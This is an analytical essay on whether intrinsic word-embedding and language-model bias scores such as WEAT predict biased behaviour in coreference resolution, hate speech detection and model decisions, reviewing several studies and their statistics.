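Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no clear positive correlation in any of the plots, whereas every plot would have shown one if WEAT scores reliably reflected a system's bias. The table summarises the correlations they describe, including those that appeared only when they separated the two editing methods.

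| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | Recall only: positive with Attract-Repel, negative with balancing | Same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, with balancing only |

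They concluded that researchers should test applications directly rather than use WEAT to judge whether debiasing has worked. The title of their paper is broader than the evidence, since coreference with word2vec showed a significant positive correlation. They had expected coreference to give the clearest result, because WEAT and WinoBias both use words about work.

The result for English hate speech matters more for Attract-Repel than the pooled plots suggest. When the two editing methods were pooled, recall showed no relation to WEAT. With Attract-Repel alone, the correlation was moderate and positive for both kinds of vectors, but an opposite correlation among the balanced vectors cancelled it out in the pooled data. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do not explain why the two methods should have opposite effects. The recall gap also varied little in absolute terms, so even a reliable correlation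 would have meant only a small change for users.

The detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with unedited fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with unedited word2vec vectors. The text and the task were the same, so the choice of training algorithm alone reversed the gap. Recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men with both kinds of vectors.

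The Spanish results are the weakest evidence in the study. Each kind of bias had only one WEAT test, the edits produced a narrower range of scores, and the lists for migrants consisted mostly of first names, which are rare in tweets. The detector also recognised abuse of women better than other abuse, so there was no bias against women in the usual sense to remove. Its F1 scores were in the high 80s for abuse of women but only in the low 60s for abuse of migrants.

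Katô and Miyao point out that if the vectors link a group more closely with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets about that group. It then catches more real abuse but also wrongly flags more harmless tweets, so recall for the group rises and precision falls. A positive correlation was therefore not always the right thing to look for. The labels on the Spanish graphs indicate that the migrant gap is the figure for migrants minus the figure for others. If so, the two correlations for migrants have the signs we would expect if the vectors affected the detector. But they come from different kinds of vectors and few data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the positive one is probably noise.

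### Matching the word lists to the task

Katô and Miyao suspected that many of the 2021 comparisons had failed because the two measures covered different biases. WEAT 7, for example, covers mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations. A system could rely heavily on one stereotype and not on the other.

They therefore ran the coreference experiment with the WinoBias occupations and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*, and again with the standard lists of WEAT 6, 7 and 8.

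For each setting, the researchers made 45 sets of vectors: one unedited, 24 from Attract-Repel with various margins and penalties, and 20 from dataset balancing. For the balancing, they kept each stereotypical sentence with a probability between 0 and 0.9, in steps of 0.1. To increase bias instead, they did the same with anti-stereotypical sentences. A probability of 0 removes every sentence of the targeted type, so some of these edits could be far stronger than those of 2021.

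They measured Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores how far apart the scores are. The table shows the range of correlations across precision, recall and F1. For the standard lists, the range also covers the three WEAT tests.

| Vectors | Word lists | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| word2vec | Standard WEAT | 0.03 to 0.11 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
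| fastText | WinoBias | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| fastText | Standard WEAT | −0.12 to −0.08 | −0.22 to −0.17 |

With the WinoBias lists, the correlations are strong and far beyond chance. With the standard lists, none is statistically significant.

A second intrinsic measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), did less well, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 on the WinoBias lists. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two attribute sets and compares how the classifier scores the two target sets. Katô and Miyao had included it because, like a real system, it learns from examples. But with these lists the classifier has only four words to learn from, which may be why similar RNSB scores went with very different WinoBias gaps.

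### Two changes at once

Katô and Miyao changed the lists for editing the vectors along with the lists for measuring them, so the contrast between the lists is weaker evidence than it seems that WEAT works when it measures the right words. They edited one group of vectors with expanded WinoBias lists and measured it with the WinoBias lists, and edited another with expanded WEAT lists and measured it with the WEAT lists. The other two combinations are missing.

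| | Measured with WinoBias lists | Measured with standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Edited with WinoBias lists | 0.83 to 0.91 | Not reported |
| Edited with standard WEAT lists | Not reported | −0.22 to 0.11 |

Attract-Repel moves only listed words. An edit with the standard lists moves *algebra*, *poetry* and *salary*, but it moves *carpenter* and *hairdresser* only if the search for neighbours added them. The edit also moves the pronouns, which changes their closeness to every occupation, but the effect on particular occupations is accidental. If the coreference gap varied mostly by chance among these vectors, no intrinsic measure could have correlated with it, even if the measure's words were well chosen.

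Testing the missing combinations would distinguish between the explanations. If the standard WEAT tests also predicted the gap among vectors edited with WinoBias lists, the choice of words for measuring would matter less than it appears to. If only the WinoBias lists predicted that gap, the mismatch in measurement would be the cause. Both calculations need only vectors and systems that Katô and Miyao already had.

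The size of the lists could also explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation for word2vec with the standard WEAT tests, while Katô and Miyao found none. The 2021 edit added ten times as many neighbours for each word, so its lists probably contained more occupations. Two of the words in the 2021 examples, *analyst* and *housekeeper*, are among the 40 in WinoBias. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the amount of Wikipedia text (3.1 billion words in 2024) and the kind of correlation.

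The edit targeted the same 40 occupations that WinoBias uses to test the system, so a smaller gap on these occupations does not show that the system would treat occupations outside this list, such as *plumber* or *florist*, more fairly. WEAT scores similarly overstate the effect of an edit that used the WEAT words. Editing with half of the occupations and testing with the other half would show how far the effect extends.

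### What pooling does to a correlation

Both studies pool vectors from Attract-Repel and vectors from balancing in a single correlation. Pooling hid a relation in the 2021 study, but it could have made a relation look more precise than it was in the 2024 study.

The 45 sets of vectors fall into five groups: 12 debiased with Attract-Repel, 10 debiased by balancing, 1 unedited, 10 over-biased by balancing and 12 over-biased with Attract-Repel. Suppose the groups are in this order on both WEAT and the coreference gap, but the order within each group is random. The groups' average ranks are then 6.5, 17.5, 23, 28.5 and 39.5. The expected Spearman correlation between the two measures is the share of the variation in rank that lies between groups, which is 7,139/7,590, or 0.94.

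Even if both measures separated only the debiased vectors from the over-biased ones, with the unedited set in the middle, the expected correlation would be 0.77. The published correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 lie between these two figures. WEAT scores could therefore reflect the direction and rough strength of an edit without predicting which of two similarly edited sets of vectors will give the fairer system.

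The correlations are still good evidence that pushing occupations towards or away from *he* and *she* changes how the coreference system resolves pronouns, because the edits came first and everything else in the setup stayed the same. But a researcher comparing two debiasing methods needs the finer distinction. Separate correlations for each method and direction would show whether WEAT scores provide it.

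Random variation in training adds some uncertainty to each point. Katô and Miyao trained ten systems on the unedited vectors to measure this variation, but the total of 216 coreference systems implies that they trained only one on each edited set.

### The explanation from subwords

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggested that fastText showed no correlation for coreference because its words share strings of letters. They expected the problem to be worse in language models, which also split words into pieces.

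The 2024 results count against this explanation. Shared strings do not affect edits by Attract-Repel, so the explanation could apply only to the balanced half of the data. If it were right, fastText should still have done clearly worse in 2024, since 20 of the 45 sets came from balancing. But with the WinoBias lists, its correlations were 0.88 to 0.91, about as high as word2vec's. Something else in the 2021 setup is a likelier cause, such as the smaller corpus or edits that barely affected the occupations.

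### A gap remains at a WEAT score of zero

Even with the matched lists, Katô and Miyao still found an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points, between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences when the WEAT score was 0. They therefore warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT.

The rest of the gap probably comes largely from the coreference system's training text, a collection called OntoNotes. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the entities identified by gendered pronouns in OntoNotes were male. Male mentions were also more than twice as likely to include a job title. A system can learn from such text to link *he* with occupations, whatever vectors it starts from. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiment, debiased vectors left a Type 1 gap of 7.9 points, and adding gender-swapped text reduced it to 1.1.

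If the gap shrinks steadily as WEAT falls, closing it by changing only the vectors would require a WEAT score below 0. The vectors would have to contain the opposite stereotype to offset the one in the training text. Attract-Repel can produce such vectors, and they might make this coreference system look fairer, but they could introduce a new bias in a system that learns from balanced text or relies directly on cosines.

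### Weak links in hate speech detection

For hate speech, matching the lists made much less difference. The table compares Katô and Miyao's correlations for the matched lists with the signs they should have if closeness to hateful words makes a detector flag more tweets.

| Gap | Expected sign | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, precision | Negative | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Gender, recall | Positive | 0.33 | 0.21 |
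| Race, precision | Positive | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Race, recall | Negative | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Katô and Miyao write that the results do not match their expectations well. All eight correlations have the expected sign, but not the expected size. Only one, 0.33, is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.021), and the eight are not independent, because precision tends to fall when recall rises and both kinds of vectors went through the same edits. Still, the figures are better read as a weak effect in the expected direction than as no effect. F1 is a poor measure for finding this effect because it combines precision and recall, which move in opposite directions.

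Their explanation for the weakness is that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The detector processes the whole tweet, and it learns from 76,496 training tweets which combinations of words matter. In WinoBias, the system instead chooses which occupation goes with *he* or *she*, which is close to what WEAT measures. If this explanation is right, an intrinsic measure should predict a system's bias best when the task depends on a direct link between two listed words, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

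### The same question for language models

Researchers soon asked whether intrinsic scores predict the behaviour of language models, whose vectors change with context. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that the existing measures did not correlate with unfair allocations in applications. Using different sentence templates with the same measure also gave incompatible results.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared such measures across 19 models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found few significant positive correlations. They then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT, a version of WEAT for language models, with words typical of toxic and harmless comments. Eight of nine correlations with measures of toxicity rose and one stayed the same. The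 largest rise, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender bias in generated text.

This was a forerunner of Katô and Miyao's matched lists, and it changed only the measurement, not the models. But the figure of 0.91 comes from at most 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text. The new words came from one dataset of toxic comments, yet correlations with bias on that dataset were only 0.04 to 0.42. Matching the kind of bias apparently helped, but taking words from the test data did not guarantee a strong correlation with that test.

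Orgad and Belinkov ran a cleaner comparison. Their intrinsic score measured how easily a program could extract gender from a model's internal vectors. The score explained 57 percent of the variation in one extrinsic measure ($r^2$ = 0.567) when they calculated it on the biographies from the occupation task, but 2.5 percent when they calculated it for the same models on WinoBias sentences. Here the mismatch must come from how the score was measured. However, the models had already learned the occupation task, so nobody could have used this score to predict the system's behaviour before building it.

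Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved from studying internal vectors to studying the associations a model expresses when prompted. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. The models first divided 100 points among possible levels of social status for each surname. In a separate task, they scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants had identical qualifications and differed only in surname.

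All eight models gave elite surnames more points for high status than common surnames, by 6 to 62 points, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Elite surnames hardly changed the models' decisions. In five models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62.1 points, but its scores for applicants differed by only 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

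This is good evidence that a strong association need not produce an unfair decision, but much weaker evidence about the correlation itself. With eight models, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and the decision effects were so close to zero that there was little for any score to predict. Abdullah X also skipped the planned robustness checks because the project had gone over budget.

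Abdullah X's models scored each applicant separately, but a choice between two people may reveal an association that separate scores do not. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it did not have to compare two candidates. It also found that associations expressed in answer to prompts correlated with a model's decisions better than embedding-based scores did.

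Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Bias after Prompting*. Using WinoBias, they measured how much more often each of four models chose an occupation when the pronoun was male. They compared this preference when the model continued the text and when it answered multiple-choice questions. Across the 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model.

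Both measurements use the same sentences and the same score, so the result mainly shows that rephrasing the task as a question doesn't change the order of the stereotypes. The strength of the bias can still change a lot. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percent with a plain question, despite the high correlation. The comparison is also between occupations within one model, whereas Abdullah X compared different models. A model's stereotypes can stay in the same order in both settings even if association scores are useless for ranking models by fairness.

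None of these three studies changed a model's associations to see what would happen to its decisions. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did so with three open models. They trained the models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with *women* and *men* as possible answers. One part of the loss makes the stereotypical answer less likely and another makes the opposite answer more likely, much as repel and attract pairs work on vectors. A further term penalises any difference between the two probabilities:

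$$\big(p_{\text{stereotypical}}-p_{\text{opposite}}\big)^2.$$

Arzaghi and colleagues added this term partly to keep the bias from reversing, which the Attract-Repel loss does nothing to prevent. A fourth term keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones.

They then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income. Gender gaps narrowed in most combinations of model, dataset and fairness measure, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between scores, because they changed the associations themselves. But the training questions were about money and work, like the predictions, so the result may depend on a close match between the edit and the task, as it did for coreference.
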